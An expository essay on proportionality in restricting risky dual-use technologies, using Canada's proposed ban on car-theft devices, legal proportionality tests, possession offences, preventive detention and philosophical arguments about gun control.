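# Proportionality in restricting risky technologies when the risk is only estimated

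## What is measured when a restriction is called proportionate?

Proportionality requires that the severity of a measure fit something else, usually the wrong a person has done or the harm the measure prevents. Criminal courts apply it when they match a sentence to a crime, and constitutional courts when they review a law that limits people's rights. Health and safety regulators follow a version of it, often without using the word, when they decide whether a product is dangerous enough to take off the market. The choice between wrong and harm often makes little difference, since people who do grave wrongs mostly do grave harm. It matters a great deal when a technology is useful to many people and dangerous in the hands of a few, because a rule that covers every user then falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. The difficulty grows if the case for the rule rests on an estimate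 of the harm rather than a count.

In February 2024, for example, the Government of Canada promised in *Federal action on combatting auto theft* (2024) to "pursue all avenues to ban" devices that thieves use to copy the wireless signals of remote car keys. The only device it named was the Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized gadget that hobbyists and security testers use to read and send radio signals. The maker replied that it had built the device for security testing and development and had taken precautions, as CTV News reported in *Ottawa to explore tougher auto-theft penalties*. The industry minister's spokesperson then told The Logic by email that only "illegitimate actors" would lose the right to import, own, sell or use such devices, according to *Feds plan to ban consumer hacking devices to fight car theft*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected even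 to this narrower plan, arguing that it would hamper researchers who expose weaknesses that manufacturers ought to fix.

The *Consultation Relating to the Use of Radiocommunication Devices in Auto Theft* (2024), published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry, lists the users whom a restriction would burden. Dealers and mechanics program replacement keys with the same kinds of device that thieves use, and security firms use them to test locks and building access. Many newer cars have a built-in garage-door transmitter that records and replays a radio signal, so it can also work as a "code grabber". Read literally, a ban on everything able to copy a signal would cover these transmitters.

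### Restrictions and punishments

A restriction is a rule that limits how people may make, sell, own or use a technology, to prevent harm. A ban forbids it for everyone. A licence allows it for people who meet a condition, such as working as a locksmith or registering their names. A limit on features leaves the technology on sale but blocks the function that makes it dangerous. A withdrawal ends the supply of something people already use, temporarily or permanently. Canada's first announcement combined a ban with a withdrawal, since the government also wanted the devices out of the shops. The spokesperson's revision was closer to a licence.

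None of these is a punishment, though each may hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), the authority imposing a punishment intends it both to burden and to condemn. A tax takes people's money, but the burden is a by-product of raising revenue. A parking ticket is meant to deter, but it doesn't condemn the driver for doing something shameful. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made condemnation central to the definition in a 1965 article, "The Expressive Function of Punishment", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* treats as the source of the idea.

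One way to tell a restriction from a punishment is to imagine that it burdens no one. A regulator who could stop the car thefts without burdening device owners would gladly do so, whereas a judge whose sentence placed no burden on the offender would not have punished anyone. The distinction is not always clear, since a ban usually has a criminal penalty behind it, so a person who defies it may be punished, and a phrase like "illegitimate actors" sounds somewhat like blame. But an owner who hands over a device because the law has changed has not been judged for her conduct.

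### Blame and expected harm

Under the culpability standard, a burden placed on a person must not exceed what that person's blameworthy conduct warrants. Culpability is how far someone is to blame for what they did, given what they intended, knew or carelessly ignored. Under the expected-harm standard, officials may impose a restriction when the harm they can expect it to prevent outweighs its burdens.

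Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms. If a plant has a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people, its expected harm is 0.05 deaths a year. A one in twenty chance each year of a single death gives the same figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the use of "risk" to mean expected harm entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical usage in many disciplines.

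A judge applying the culpability standard asks what an individual user did and intended. A regulator applying the expected-harm standard asks whoever proposes a rule how much harm will follow with and without it, and what burden it will place on everyone it covers. The character of any particular owner is irrelevant to the regulator's question. A mechanic who owns a key programmer is not culpable, yet her device may be part of the reason for a restriction. Conversely, a man who buys a device to steal a car and cannot get it to work is clearly culpable, but taking the device away from everyone because of him would prevent no harm.

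In 2024 Canada's Parliament made it a crime to possess a device suitable for car theft with the intention of stealing a car, and to distribute one knowing that someone has used it for theft or that the recipient intends to. The maximum sentence is ten years. Parliament also gave the minister powers under the Radiocommunication Act to regulate such devices for everybody, whatever their intentions. The Government of Canada, in its *Government Response to the Report 1 of the Standing Committee* (2026), defended the offences as a way to target would-be criminals while leaving the devices legally available for legitimate commercial and private use. As of January 2026 officials were still working on regulations under the general powers.

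Criminal law has been justified by expected harm as well as by blame. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought punishment was itself an evil, excusable only if it prevented a greater one, which is the expected-harm standard applied to prisons. The culpability standard draws its support from the rival, retributive tradition, which bases punishment on what the offender deserves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart helped clarify the dispute by separating three questions: why punish at all, who may be punished, and how much. The same questions apply to restrictions. Nearly everyone agrees that preventing theft is a good reason for a rule about theft devices, but people disagree about whether the rule may burden those who steal nothing, and how much.

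### The four-step legal test

Courts that review restrictions have their own procedure for judging proportionality. German administrative courts developed it in the late nineteenth century, largely to check police discretion. The Supreme Court of Canada gave it a structured form in *R v Oakes* (1986), and in 2013 Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, restated it in four steps that the whole court accepted. The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) reproduces his wording. A town that wants to restrict fireworks can illustrate each step.

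1. Legitimate aim: the objective must be important enough to justify limiting a right. Preventing burns qualifies. Ruining a shopkeeper whom the mayor dislikes does not.
2. Suitability: the measure must have a rational connection to the objective. A ban on red fireworks fails if buyers will simply take the green ones and burn themselves just as often.
3. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would do the job. A total ban fails if an age limit would prevent the same burns.
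4. Balancing: the harm to the people affected must not outweigh the likely benefit. A town that forbids sparklers to everyone, to prevent one blistered finger a year, fails here even if nothing milder would save the finger.

The second step is the easiest to pass. Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a government guide to the Oakes test, describes it as requiring a causal link between the measure and the goal, and a weak link may be enough. The strength of the link matters more at the fourth step, where in Lord Reed's formulation the importance of the objective counts only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". Without this clause, a government could justify almost any restriction by naming a serious enough danger.

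Lord Reed was writing about such a danger in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the UK Treasury had ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, in order to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The UK Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four, according to its own summary. Nobody doubted that nuclear proliferation was serious. But the majority found that the risk came with international banking in general and that comparable banks posed the same risk, so singling out one of them was arbitrary and out of proportion to anything the order could achieve. Lord Reed dissented. The judges applied the same test to the same facts and still split almost evenly, which suggests that the test's steps mainly help judges organise their reasoning and do less to settle the outcome.

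At the third step, a judge with any imagination can think of something slightly milder than what the legislature chose, as the American justice Harry Blackmun warned. Lord Reed therefore asked only whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". There is a real alternative in the Canadian case. The proposed *Regulations Amending the Motor Vehicle Safety Regulations (Theft Protection)* (2025), published in the Canada Gazette, would update the standards for immobilisers, the systems that stop an engine from starting without the right key. This would put the burden on carmakers instead of device owners. But the standards cover new vehicles, and the transport department has no authority under the same act over later additions such as software patches. Millions of cars already on the road would stay as they are, so whether the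 alternative makes a device ban unnecessary depends on how large a shortfall in preventing theft counts as unacceptable.

None of the four steps involves blame. The test is closer to the expected-harm standard, but unlike that standard, it requires the court to consider how severely the measure affects the people it covers. A judge therefore need not treat a severe burden on a few people as equal to a trivial burden on many just because the totals are the same.

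### What is known and what is estimated

People infer an estimated risk from models, tests or analogies, while a demonstrated risk has shown up in recorded harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives the example of machine parts. Engineers can read the failure rate of an old component off long records of its use, but for a new type they have only expert estimates. Most real probabilities lie between these two cases, and some move from one to the other. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor. Engineers then studied actual accidents and made the injuries much rarer and less severe.

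A single case can involve both demonstrated and estimated harm. The rise in car theft in Canada is demonstrated, with ISED reporting increases of 50% in Quebec and 48.3% in Ontario in 2022. The share of those thefts that depends on any one device is an estimate, and the estimate for the Flipper Zero is contested.

The public argument tended to confuse how likely the harm is with whether the measure would prevent it. According to The Logic, the maker of the Flipper Zero challenged the minister to produce evidence of thefts with the device. Police records could in principle settle how likely that harm is. The EFF argued that the device is a poor tool for stealing cars compared with more specialised equipment. If that is right, restricting it would do little to prevent theft. A person can be certain about the harm and still doubt the remedy, as with signal jammers, which Canadian law already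 prohibits but which, by ISED's account, car thieves actively use.

Doubt about the remedy is harder to remove, because it concerns how people will behave under a rule that does not yet exist. Even after a rule takes effect, the evidence can mislead. Car theft in Canada was 19.1% lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to an industry count cited by the Government of Canada. The device regulations had not yet been written, but if they had come into force that January, they would probably have received some of the credit. Stiffer criminal penalties, more port inspections and better police data-sharing were all in place by then, and their effects cannot be separated using this figure alone.

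### A worked example

An invented case helps show what each standard measures. Suppose a tool has 1,000,000 users, of whom about 100 a year misuse it, and each misuse does 2 million dollars of damage. A given user has a one in ten thousand chance of misusing it each year, and the expected harm is 200 million dollars a year, or 200 dollars per user. A ban would prevent 60% of that harm (some people would get the tool anyway, or find another) and would cost each user 100 dollars a year in lost usefulness. Requiring a licence would prevent 40% of the harm and cost each user 20 dollars a year.

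| | Ban | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses prevented per year | 60 | 40 |
| Harm averted per year | $120 million | $80 million |
| Cost to all users per year | $100 million | $20 million |
| Harm averted minus cost | $20 million | $60 million |

These are point estimates, single best guesses with no range around them, and allowing for error in them takes a further calculation. On these figures, both measures meet the expected-harm standard because each averts harm worth more than it costs, and the licence does so by a wider margin. Moving from the licence to the ban averts another 40 million dollars of harm but costs users another 80 million. That is 4 million dollars for each of the 20 extra misuses prevented, each of which would have done 2 million dollars of damage. The ban therefore passes a test of whether its benefits exceed its costs but fails a comparison with the licence.

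The necessity step does not catch this by itself. If a milder alternative must achieve the same result as the ban, the licence does not qualify, because it leaves 20 more misuses a year, and the ban passes. Under Lord Reed's looser wording, a court would have to decide whether losing a third of the ban's effect is an unacceptable compromise. The court cannot settle that by arithmetic, though the arithmetic does show what must be given up to achieve the last third.

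The culpability standard starts with the users' conduct. Of the million users, 999,900 do not misuse the technology in a given year, so their conduct warrants no burden, yet they would bear 99.99 million of the ban's 100 million dollars. If a restriction had to be justified by blame, as a punishment must be, the licence would fail along with the ban, because even 20 dollars is more than a blameless user deserves to pay.

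## What does criminal law allow against people who have only created a risk?

Retributivists hold that punishment must match what an offender deserves, but they disagree about what desert can justify. Some think the state ought to make guilty people suffer in proportion to their wrongs because they deserve it, even if this makes nobody safer. Others treat desert only as a limit. They think the state may punish to deter or protect, but never more than the offender deserves, so it may not punish an innocent person at all. The culpability standard applies this limit to burdens of every kind. Both views need a way to work out what a person deserves, which is difficult when the person has only made a harm more likely.

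### Measuring what a wrong deserves

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that deserved punishment equals r × H, where H is the size of the harm and r is the offender's degree of responsibility for it, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose a broken arm counts as 10. A man who breaks his neighbour's arm on purpose, so that r is 1, deserves 10. If he breaks it by swinging a ladder about without looking, and r is 0.3, he deserves 3. If he has a seizure and falls on her, r is 0 and he deserves no punishment. The numbers have no natural unit, so the formula alone cannot convert a 3 into weeks in prison or a fine in pounds.

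The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch distinguished two kinds of proportionality in punishment. Ordinal proportionality requires equally serious crimes to receive equally severe penalties, more serious crimes to receive heavier ones, and the gaps between penalties to reflect the gaps in seriousness. Cardinal proportionality concerns how severe the scale is as a whole. A country that gives a week in prison for theft and a month for robbery ranks the two crimes just as well as a country that gives one year and four. Von Hirsch thought that what offenders deserve sets only loose limits on the scale, ruling out, for example, ten years for shoplifting. Desert is therefore a better guide to how penalties should compare than to how severe they should be overall, and a penalty for creating a risk is easiest to criticise when it exceeds the penalty for hurting someone.

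Ranking offences requires a measure of harm that covers more than physical injury. *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice* (Sorell 2016) sets out one proposed by von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg. They ask how far a typical case of the offence lowers the victim's standard of living, on a scale that starts at bare subsistence, and which of the victim's interests it affects: physical integrity, material amenity, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy. Homicide ranks highest because it takes away subsistence. A battery with no lasting injury ranks far lower, though the humiliation adds to its gravity. The assessment then combines the harm with the offender's culpability.

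One thief climbs into a flat at night and steals a cheap radio, while another steals a parked car worth fifty times as much. The car's owner has lost an amenity that money can replace. The tenant has also lost her privacy at home, so the burglary may well be the more harmful offence despite the smaller financial loss. If the burglar was a confused drunk who thought the flat was his own, he is less culpable and may deserve less punishment than the car thief. How much less is a matter of judgement, because there is no fixed rule for weighing harm against blame.

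Sorell objects that this works only for crimes with identifiable victims. Counterfeiting and tax fraud may hurt nobody in particular, but if enough people commit them, they weaken the institutions that keep everyone above subsistence. He would therefore also count a crime as serious if it would have that effect when committed generally or in an organised way, and legislators have evidence that people are committing it on that scale.

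### Where risk enters

Read literally, Nozick's formula, which multiplies responsibility (r) by harm (H), gives no punishment to a reckless driver who hits nobody, because H is zero. An obvious repair is to let H stand for expected harm. Suppose a death counts as 1,000 and a driver overtakes on a blind bend with a one in a hundred chance of killing someone. The expected harm is 10, so if r is 0.5 for recklessness, he deserves 5. If he kills someone, he deserves 500 for the same driving. Retributivists who cannot accept this gap grade both drivers by the risk they took, while those who think results matter accept at least some of it. English legislators did not adopt the formula or settle this dispute. According to Martin Wasik's *Time to Repeal the Firearms Minimum Sentence Provision*, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 told judges to consider the offender's culpability and any harm "caused or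 risked".

A reckless person knows of an unreasonable risk and takes it anyway. Someone who attempts murder is more at fault, because they intend the death even though they fail to cause it. Endangerment offences make creating the risk itself a crime. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, give the example of the German Criminal Code, under which driving while unfit through drink carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the driver thereby endangers someone's life, limb or valuable property.

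Possession offences apply earlier still, when a person holds an object that he or somebody else might later misuse. An English case from September 2026 illustrates that the crime comes before the use. A man had attacked another with a crutch within a second or two of receiving it, so he had used a weapon but had hardly been carrying one around. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for possessing an offensive weapon, as reported in Solicitors Journal's *Kalinga v R* (2026).

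Offences that punish people for creating a risk let the police step in before anyone is harmed. The criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth accepts that purpose but doubts that these offences are the right means. His paper *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility* (2017) compares them with basic tenets of the common law: people answer for what they do, not for failing to prevent what others do; nobody else causes what an informed adult freely chooses to do; and courts should presume that a crime requires fault. Many possession offences require no proof that the possessor intended any further crime. Ashworth judges that these satisfy none of the tenets, because the harm lies in the future, it may depend on another person's choice, and the possessor may not know what he has.

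### A replica gun in its wrapping

Ashworth has discussed the English case *Rehman and Wood*. Rehman had bought a replica gun as a collector's model. Nobody had converted it to fire, he had no ammunition for it, and it was still in its original wrapping. He had no criminal record and pleaded guilty at the first opportunity. But the gun was on a list of prohibited firearms for which Parliament had set a minimum sentence of five years, and the trial judge imposed it. The Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to 12 months under a clause that allows shorter sentences in "exceptional circumstances". Lord Woolf, giving the judgment, said that a deterrent sentence cannot deter someone who has no idea that he is doing anything wrong.

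Even 12 months is hard to explain on a retributive scale, because Rehman's r was close to zero and the risk that his model gun would hurt anyone was very small. Ashworth concludes that many risk-based possession offences are unfair, but he accepts two kinds. The first requires proof of a further intent, so the possessor has already decided to do something wrong. The second punishes a failure to keep a dangerous object safe, where the fault lies in the carelessness. Canada's offence of possessing a car-theft device with the intention of stealing a car is of the first kind, but a ban on simply owning the device would not be.

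In *Nasir Zahid v R* (2010), English judges made a serious argument for convicting people who possess ammunition even if they honestly mistook it for something else. Police who had arrested Zahid over an unpaid traffic fine found two live bullets in his jacket and 38 more in a washbag at his house. He said he had picked up a package outside his front door and thought it contained bolts or screws left by workmen. His lawyer argued that an honest mistake should be a defence. The judges disagreed, relying on an earlier ruling that anyone could tell such a story and prosecutors could seldom disprove it. For example, a gangster might plausibly say he thought his violin case contained a violin. The judges accepted that the rule was unfair to a genuinely innocent carrier, but said this had to be balanced against protecting the public from very dangerous weapons. Zahid's own case gives them some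 support, since the trial judge heard his explanation and found it "utterly improbable".

In a criminal court, the expected-harm standard makes a good case for convicting without proof of knowledge, at least where the object is as dangerous as live ammunition. It makes a much weaker case for a long sentence when the judge believes the defendant did not know. Wasik describes a woman called Boateng who was sentenced to five years, reduced to two on appeal, although the courts accepted that she did not know a bag left at her flat contained a gun. He also reports that English appeal judges have grown less willing to find circumstances exceptional. In Scotland, where the same minimum sentence applies, a man bought a stun gun disguised as a torch "out of curiosity", tried it on himself and left it in a rucksack for two years. His five-year sentence was upheld, according to the Law Society of Scotland's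 *Five year sentence upheld for possessing £12 disguised stun gun* (2017).

Wasik finds very little evidence that mandatory minimum sentences for firearms deter people, although supporters of such sentences appeal to deterrence and harsh penalties might conceivably make people more careful about what they store for their friends. The Supreme Court of Canada took similar research seriously in *R v Nur* (2015), when it struck down mandatory minimums of three and five years for possessing a prohibited or restricted gun that is loaded or has ammunition close by. The majority considered a licensed, responsible owner who stores his unloaded gun safely but makes a mistake about where he may keep it. Three years in prison would be grossly disproportionate for him, and the court would not allow such a punishment "simply to send a message". It treated what an offender deserves as an upper limit on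 his punishment. It upheld Nur's own 40-month sentence because he had been carrying a loaded semi-automatic and threw it away when the police arrived.

### When the harm depends on someone else's choice

A gun left in a parked car hurts nobody until a thief fires it. Von Hirsch calls this kind of harm remote, and Duff and Marshall go through the forms he distinguishes. Harm can be remote because it depends on someone else's later choice, as with the gun. It can be remote because it accumulates, as when a thousand households' rubbish poisons a river that one household's rubbish would not harm. Or it can be remote because the forbidden conduct is usually dangerous but happens not to be in a particular case, as when a driver is over the alcohol limit but still steady.

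Intervening choices by other people matter most for technologies that a few people misuse, because nearly all the harm results from those choices. In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), A. P. Simester and von Hirsch argue that a legislature may criminalise conduct for its remote harm only if that harm can fairly be imputed to the person who acts. As Ferzan explains in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013), they treat both wrongfulness and harm as conditions of criminalisation. The further a person's conduct is from the eventual harm, the harder it is to call the conduct wrong on account of that harm, unless she has some "normative involvement" in what the other person does. Helping or encouraging him would be the clearest case. The eventual harm must also be of a kind that legislators could properly criminalise if it followed directly. Simester and von Hirsch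 therefore reject the argument that drug use should be a crime because it makes people lazy, since laziness isn't a crime.

Dennis Baker, another criminal-law theorist, defends a similar limit. He argues that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for someone else's independent criminal choice unless she has implicated herself in it, for instance by intentionally assisting it. Suppose a dealer sells a key programmer to a man who has just explained which car he means to steal. On either account, she is partly responsible for the theft. If she instead sells the device to a locksmith and his apprentice later steals a car with it, she is not responsible for the theft, no matter how foreseeable it is that thieves will get hold of some key programmers.

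Duff and Marshall think this may define responsibility too narrowly. Citizens arguably owe each other some care about what their conduct makes possible, so a person who leaves a loaded gun on a café table does wrong even if she means no harm. But the scope of such a duty is very unclear. A legal duty to take reasonable care not to make crime too easy would give little guidance, and reasonable people would disagree about what it required.

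Ferzan argues that fair imputation needs an account of what makes conduct wrong, which Simester and von Hirsch never fully supply. If wrongfulness is the limit on criminalizing remote harms, and the theory does not specify when selling or keeping a dual-use object is wrongful, legislators can stretch that limit nearly as far as they like. The objection is fair, though it affects hard cases more than easy ones such as the locksmith's supplier, who is innocent under most accounts of wrongdoing.

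### Two routes from harm to a criminal offence

Duff and Marshall show that the "harm principle", which liberals have invoked since John Stuart Mill, is two principles. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, legislators have good reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, they have good reason to regulate conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, whether or not the conduct is itself harmful. Writers conflate the two because they often give the same result, as they do for a driver too drunk to drive safely. They give different results when a rule covers people who endanger nobody.

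| Conduct | Harmful Conduct Principle | Harm Prevention Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Driving while unfit through drink | Reason to criminalise | Reason to regulate |
| Driving over the alcohol limit without knowing whether one is impaired | Reason to criminalise, since the driver takes an unjustified risk | Reason to regulate |
| Driving over the limit after tests have shown that one is unimpaired | No reason | Reason to regulate |
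| Keeping a gun carefully but without a licence | No reason | Reason to regulate |

The argument for fixed speed and alcohol limits is that the alternatives work less well. A government could merely urge people to drive safely, but some would ignore it, and even conscientious drivers would be unsure how fast or how sober was safe enough. It could publish guidelines, but drivers overrate their own skill and would make exceptions for themselves. Fixed limits do not depend on drivers' judgment of their own skill, although they inevitably catch some drivers who really are safe. Exempting skilful drivers would not solve this problem, since they would have to take a test to prove their skill, and a skilful driver who skipped the test would be breaking a rule without endangering anyone.

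A regulation alone does not make anything a crime or condemn anyone, so the requirement of wrongfulness does not yet apply. The government must show that the rule prevents harm efficiently and that its burdens are reasonable, including the burdens on people who don't need it. Duff and Marshall argue that citizens then have a civic duty to obey, and that breaking the rule wrongs the fellow citizens whose safety it serves. A court condemns that breach, so a driver convicted of being over the limit should not receive a heavier sentence for being dangerous unless the prosecutor has proved that she was.

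This offers a way around Ashworth's objection, but only for a well-made rule. The wrong in unlicensed possession is failing to do one's share in a common scheme of protection. A person can commit this wrong without evil intention, but only with some fault. Duff and Marshall would require that the offender at least ought to have known the facts that put her in breach. Boateng, who did not know about the gun in the bag, would have a defence.

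One can still ask why a breach of this kind should be a crime. German law treats many such breaches as regulatory offences outside the criminal code and imposes penalties rather than punishments. Similarly, people seldom think much worse of a neighbour who forgot to renew a licence. Defenders of regulation can therefore say that the complaint about blame is exaggerated, because a small fine expresses hardly any blame. Duff and Marshall accept that a separate system might sometimes be better, but insist that the breach is a wrong and so a proper candidate for the criminal law.

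Even on the culpability standard, then, a person can deserve a modest penalty for ignoring a licensing rule. But this argument holds only if the penalty is modest. Five years in prison for a replica in its wrapping is not a modest penalty for a lapse in paperwork, whatever the statute calls it. The argument also doesn't justify the licence itself, which burdens people who have broken no rule and who may have a complaint of their own.

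### Orders against people whom no court has convicted

Some restrictions apply to a person considered dangerous, without requiring a conviction. The best-known English example was the anti-social behaviour order (ASBO), which magistrates made in civil proceedings. It could forbid a person to enter part of a town, for instance, or to meet certain friends. Breaking the order was a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament has since replaced the ASBO, but in 2017 Ashworth counted more than 20 preventive orders that followed its model. In a more severe example, the Home Secretary could impose restrictions on a person she reasonably believed to be involved in terrorism, and a court reviewed the decision afterwards.

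Ashworth objects that an anti-social behaviour order (ASBO) amounted to a personal criminal code, because it could make it a crime for one person and nobody else to use a trampoline in the garden or walk past a playground. He also objects to prohibitions on ordinary activities, such as shopping or living at home, and to heavy sentences for breach. Simester and von Hirsch, as Ferzan reports, call the arrangement two-step criminalisation and object on constitutional grounds that legislators in a democracy should decide what is a crime, and decide it for everyone, whereas an ASBO let a judge decide it for one defendant.

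The legal philosopher John Gardner rejects one part of this argument, Ashworth and Lucia Zedner's proposal to treat a measure as criminal if it is punitive in effect. He replied that tobacco taxes and higher insurance premiums for bad drivers also attach unpleasant consequences to what people do, and that they do not become criminal law merely by becoming severe. He seems right, but a prison term for breaking an order is a punishment, and the two-step criticism concerns who created the crime.

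Sorell defends preventive measures on a different ground, the size of the harm. He would accept secret and highly intrusive policing to prevent a planned terrorist massacre, and he denies that preventive orders are wrong in general. His support weakens as the crimes become less serious. He criticizes the breadth of the UK's Serious Crime Act 2007, which allows preventive measures against a long list of offences that includes both people trafficking and copyright infringement.

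### Detention on a prediction

Detention before trial is the most severe restriction that courts commonly impose on unconvicted people. The official reason for it is the risk that they will abscond, interfere with witnesses or commit an offence. In a chapter of Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, the philosopher R. A. Duff reports that 8,304 people, 10.5% of the prison population in England, were awaiting trial in custody at the end of 2021. Courts in England acquit about 15% of the people they detain before trial and give about another 30% a sentence other than prison.

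Duff objects that a state must treat responsible adults as able to choose not to offend. A state that locks someone up because she might commit a crime tells her "We do not trust you", and she can answer that she has done nothing to lose that trust. Even if she is guilty of the crime charged, that answer holds until someone proves her guilt. Warning her, or intervening once she has started to commit a crime, respects her choice in a way that detention does not.

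Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen, by contrast, propose detaining every American defendant with more than one felony conviction in the previous three years. They estimate that innocent defendants would spend an additional 5,671 person-years in jail and that at least 87,000 violent crimes would be prevented, or about 15 for each of those years. They add that a state which releases someone with such a record is directly responsible for what he does next. Duff answers that the state must protect people by legitimate means, and that the legitimacy of detention is the point in dispute. His position is consistent, but if the estimate is anywhere near correct, it would allow many violent crimes that detention could prevent. Duff accepts that a society which treats its members as responsible has to live with some risk.

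The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that if a certain probability of violence justifies detaining a defendant, it should justify detaining anyone else who is equally likely to be violent, because a criminal charge does not make a person more dangerous. She is willing to consider detention for both. Duff once concluded that it was justified for neither, but he now looks for something that sets defendants apart. A person awaiting trial has a motive to flee, and she owes her fellow citizens some assurance that she won't. Usually a promise or a condition such as surrendering a passport is enough. But if she has recently jumped bail, she has shown herself untrustworthy, and a court may refuse to trust her again.

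Duff distinguishes the existence of a risk that someone will be violent from that person presenting a risk. If what looks like an unexploded bomb turns out to be a theatre prop, there was a danger that it would explode, but the object was never dangerous. Similarly, statistics may show that unemployed single men of 21 commit more violence than elderly widows. There is then a risk that a particular young man in that group will be violent, but he may be entirely peaceable, and only his own past conduct could show that he presents a risk. If homelessness makes a defendant likely to miss his trial, the court should find him help with housing. Some American assessment tools class people as high risk at an 8% chance of arrest within six months.

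Duff offers the driving licence as a partial analogy. The state trusts people to drive once they meet certain conditions, and takes the licence away from those whose bad driving is serious or frequent enough. He does not object to every restriction on people who have done nothing wrong. He thinks airport security checks and pandemic stay-at-home orders are easier to justify when they apply to everyone, and more troubling when officials aim them at people who merely fit a profile.

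## Does a general restriction wrong the users who harm no one?

A restriction that covers everyone avoids Duff's complaint about officials who single people out, but it burdens people who would never have hurt anybody. The fullest philosophical discussion of whether this wrongs them is in the debate over gun control in the United States. Part of that debate is about how many lives gun laws save, if any. The rest is about principle. Even if we knew exactly how many lives a ban would save, we could still ask whether the state may disarm harmless owners to save them. The same question arises for any technology that most users handle safely.

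### The risk a group poses and the risk a person poses

In *Debating Gun Control* (2016), the libertarian-leaning philosopher Lester Hunt argues against gun control and his co-author David DeGrazia defends it. Hunt distinguishes type-risk, which a whole group imposes on the population, from token-risk, which a particular person or company imposes. In the invented case of a tool with a million users and 100 misuses a year, the type-risk is those 100 misuses. The token-risk is close to zero for a careful mechanic and high for a man who has told his friends which car he means to steal. According to Mises Wire's sympathetic review, *The Philosophy of Gun Control*, Hunt denies that type-risk can justify coercion, except perhaps in a catastrophic social collapse such as widespread mob violence. He says that restricting all gun owners because some kill is "'punishing' (or penalizing)" people for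 what others do.

Hunt accepts some general restrictions. In *Why Gun Control Is Unjust* (FEE, 2017), he compares his car with the revolver he inherited from his father. The car pollutes a little every time he drives it, so every driver contributes to the harm, and he thinks limits on cars are reasonable to some extent, but the revolver has never hurt anyone. Simester and von Hirsch's demand for fair imputation in the criminal law rests on a similar idea, which Hunt extends to rules that need not condemn anyone.

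The distinction is harder to apply than these examples suggest, because nobody can observe one person's token-risk. Officials estimate it from features the person shares with others, such as a conviction for assault, and plenty of people with such a conviction will never shoot anyone. Hunt nonetheless accepts laws that keep guns from people with relevant criminal records. As DeBrabander points out in *Debating Gun Control*, a review of the book, Hunt also accepts licensing, perhaps with a safety course, and a waiting period before purchase to reduce suicides. A waiting period delays every buyer because of a few, so it responds to type-risk. Hunt can answer that by "gun control" he means restricting the access of competent, law-abiding adults, and that a short wait leaves their access intact. But then his objection depends on the size of the burden as well as on who causes the harm, and he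 needs to explain how much a state may ask of innocent people.

### Huemer's argument

The philosopher Michael Huemer has a more definite answer. He first gave it in 2003, and in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* (2016) he presents it as an argument against a complete ban on private guns. The argument, slightly expanded, is as follows.

1. People have a right to defend themselves, and therefore a right to own a gun, which for many of them is the most effective means of defence.
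2. A ban infringes this right, and some people will suffer death or serious injury because of it.
3. A state may infringe a person's rights only if doing so prevents harms many times greater than the harm it causes.
4. Nobody can reasonably claim that a ban would prevent many times more harm than it caused.
5. A ban is therefore impermissible.

Huemer supports the second step with a story. A killer breaks into a house, and his victim reaches for a gun that would have saved her. An accomplice grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs her to death. Huemer thinks the accomplice has done something almost as bad as murder. He thinks a state that takes people's guns does the same thing, because it can predict that some of them will die without a weapon. In his view it doesn't matter that officials can't say which ones, just as someone who ties up a family where wolves roam is no less guilty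 because he doesn't know which of them the wolves will eat.

Huemer also does not think that the police make up for the loss of a means of self-defense. In 1972 Ruth Bunnell called the police in San Jose, California, to say that her estranged husband was on his way to kill her. They told her to call back when he arrived, but he stabbed her to death before she could. Her estate sued the city, and the court dismissed the case, ruling that the police had owed her no duty of protection. Huemer argues that if a government accepts no obligation to protect a particular person, it cannot fairly forbid her to protect herself.

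The third step matters most for restrictions in general. Huemer defends it with a familiar case in moral philosophy, in which a sheriff can prevent a riot that may kill several people only by framing an innocent man. Almost everyone thinks the sheriff must not frame him, even though more people will suffer if he doesn't. Huemer does not treat the prohibition as absolute. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (2019), he allows that the sheriff should frame the man if that would prevent a third world war.

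Let B be the expected harm a restriction prevents, and C the expected harm it causes to the people whose rights it infringes. Huemer's condition is then B > k × C, where k is large enough to count as "many times". If k is 1, this is the expected-harm standard. As k grows, the condition approaches the culpability standard, on which no benefit to others could justify burdening a blameless person. Huemer doesn't give a value for k. He denies that one may murder an innocent person to prevent two murders and says "perhaps" about preventing a thousand, which leaves legislators a very wide range.

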